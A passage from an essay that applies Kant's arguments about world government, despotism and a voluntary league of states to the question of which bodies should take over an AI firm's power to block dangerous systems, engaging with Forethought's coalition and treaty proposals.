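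A group that waits for the handover date gains only if the successor is weaker than the firm, because the successor takes over the means of blocking dangerous systems. Replacing the date with a condition would not deter the group either, because it could stay quiet until the firm declared the danger over, and then begin. Only permanent control would defeat a strategy of waiting, so if the objection ruled out dates, it would rule out every kind of handover.

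The remaining part of the objection is that the weeks around the change will be risky, as new people learn unfamiliar tools. The successor could therefore start running the defences in month 30, with the firm's staff on call until month 42. A possible extension also helps a little, since a rival cannot be sure until late when the change will come.

### Who should receive the power

The conference has to settle what kind of body will take over. A single authority for the whole world is the obvious choice, but it has a serious drawback. Forethought thinks the first AGI project might become a world government in all but name. If it did, a single authority that took over the whole project would inherit that power, and the deadline would have changed only who held it.

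Kant preferred many separate states, even with the constant risk of war between them, to one power that has outgrown the rest and absorbed them (8:367). He thought laws lose their force as a government's reach expands, and that such a power would become a "soulless despotism" and eventually collapse into anarchy.

Interpreters disagree about why a world state worried Kant. Fang thinks Kant considered it more prone to despotism than an ordinary state because its ruler would face none of the foreign competition that pushes other rulers to leave people free, and because its decisions would be so remote from most people's lives that few would follow them closely enough to object. Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace*, denies that Kant thought a world state more likely to be despotic. On her reading, he objects to forcing states into one. People who already live under public law govern themselves,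 at least in principle, and the strongest state would probably set the terms of any union it imposed. Even people who want to be rid of a tyrant may not want to live under their liberator's constitution.

Both readings bear on the firm. If Fang is right, a single successor would be no safer than the firm, because it too would face no outside competition. If Kleingeld is right, the conference may not impose its text on peoples who refuse it, however good the text is.

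Most readers think Kant settled for his peacekeeping league instead. Kleingeld argues that he saw the league as a first step, and that his ideal remained a federation with power to enforce common laws, which states would join voluntarily.

The conference could follow this pattern by dividing the firm's power before anyone receives it. Each people's own legislature could take over most of the firm's decisions, such as who may use AI in schools or what hospitals pay for it, without a world body. The common task would be limited to finding and stopping systems that could harm people everywhere. A league with no means of enforcement could not do this, but its members could agree to enforcement among themselves on this one subject. That agreement would be a small part of the federation Kleingeld describes, and Kant could hardly object to it if the members joined freely.

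Countries that stay out of the league are a harder problem. Kant argues that weaker states may not jointly attack a neighbour that has grown formidable on the assumption that it will oppress them because it can. Announcing that they act on this principle would bring on the attack they fear. So the league may not attack a country merely because its laboratories are improving, though it may surely defend its members against a system that is already breaking into their power grids. Many cases fall in between, and Kant does not say where to draw the line.

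Forethought would give control to a coalition of democracies instead of a body that represents everyone, partly because the United States is unlikely to give up so much power. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the coalition. Finally, it argues that most of the gain in moral diversity comes early. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number by a hundred million, and then including all eight billion multiplies it by only 80.

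On that last argument, the purpose of representation is to collect a good sample of opinions. For Kant, a woman in Jakarta who lives under rules that nobody made in her name has a complaint that is no weaker because many Americans and Germans have a vote. The practical argument is better. It supports letting a coalition go first, as Kant expected one republic to do, though his league would not rule over outsiders while it grew.

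The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* comes closer to doing so. Votes would depend on equity, of which the United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15%. Their combined 67% is just over the two-thirds needed for a major decision, so the nine founders could pass one against the opposition of everybody who joined later. Countries outside the project would receive a share of the profits and a commitment that nobody would use the AI to violate their sovereignty. If they had no means of stopping the project, they would depend on that promise much as they had depended on the firm's. In the worked example, at least two of the five keys should therefore go to courts in countries outside any founding coalition, since two are enough to block a release.

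Voting shares are hard to set under any scheme. Forethought points out that giving each country an equal vote would give people in very small countries far more power than people elsewhere, and that if votes followed population, a country could take control by adding citizens, perhaps digital ones. It proposes fixing the shares in advance, but admits that they could become very disproportionate. The conference might instead adopt a new common rule only if most member peoples support it and those supporters contain most of the members' total human population. Flaws in the voting rule matter less the narrower the common body's task is.

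Kant hoped that peace would rest on a balance among states in lively competition. Competition between the builders of advanced AI is part of the danger, so the conference would have good reason to restrain it. It would have no such reason to discourage rivalry between the governments that oversee the successor, because courts in five countries that distrust one another are less likely to all overlook the same abuse than courts in five countries that share a patron.
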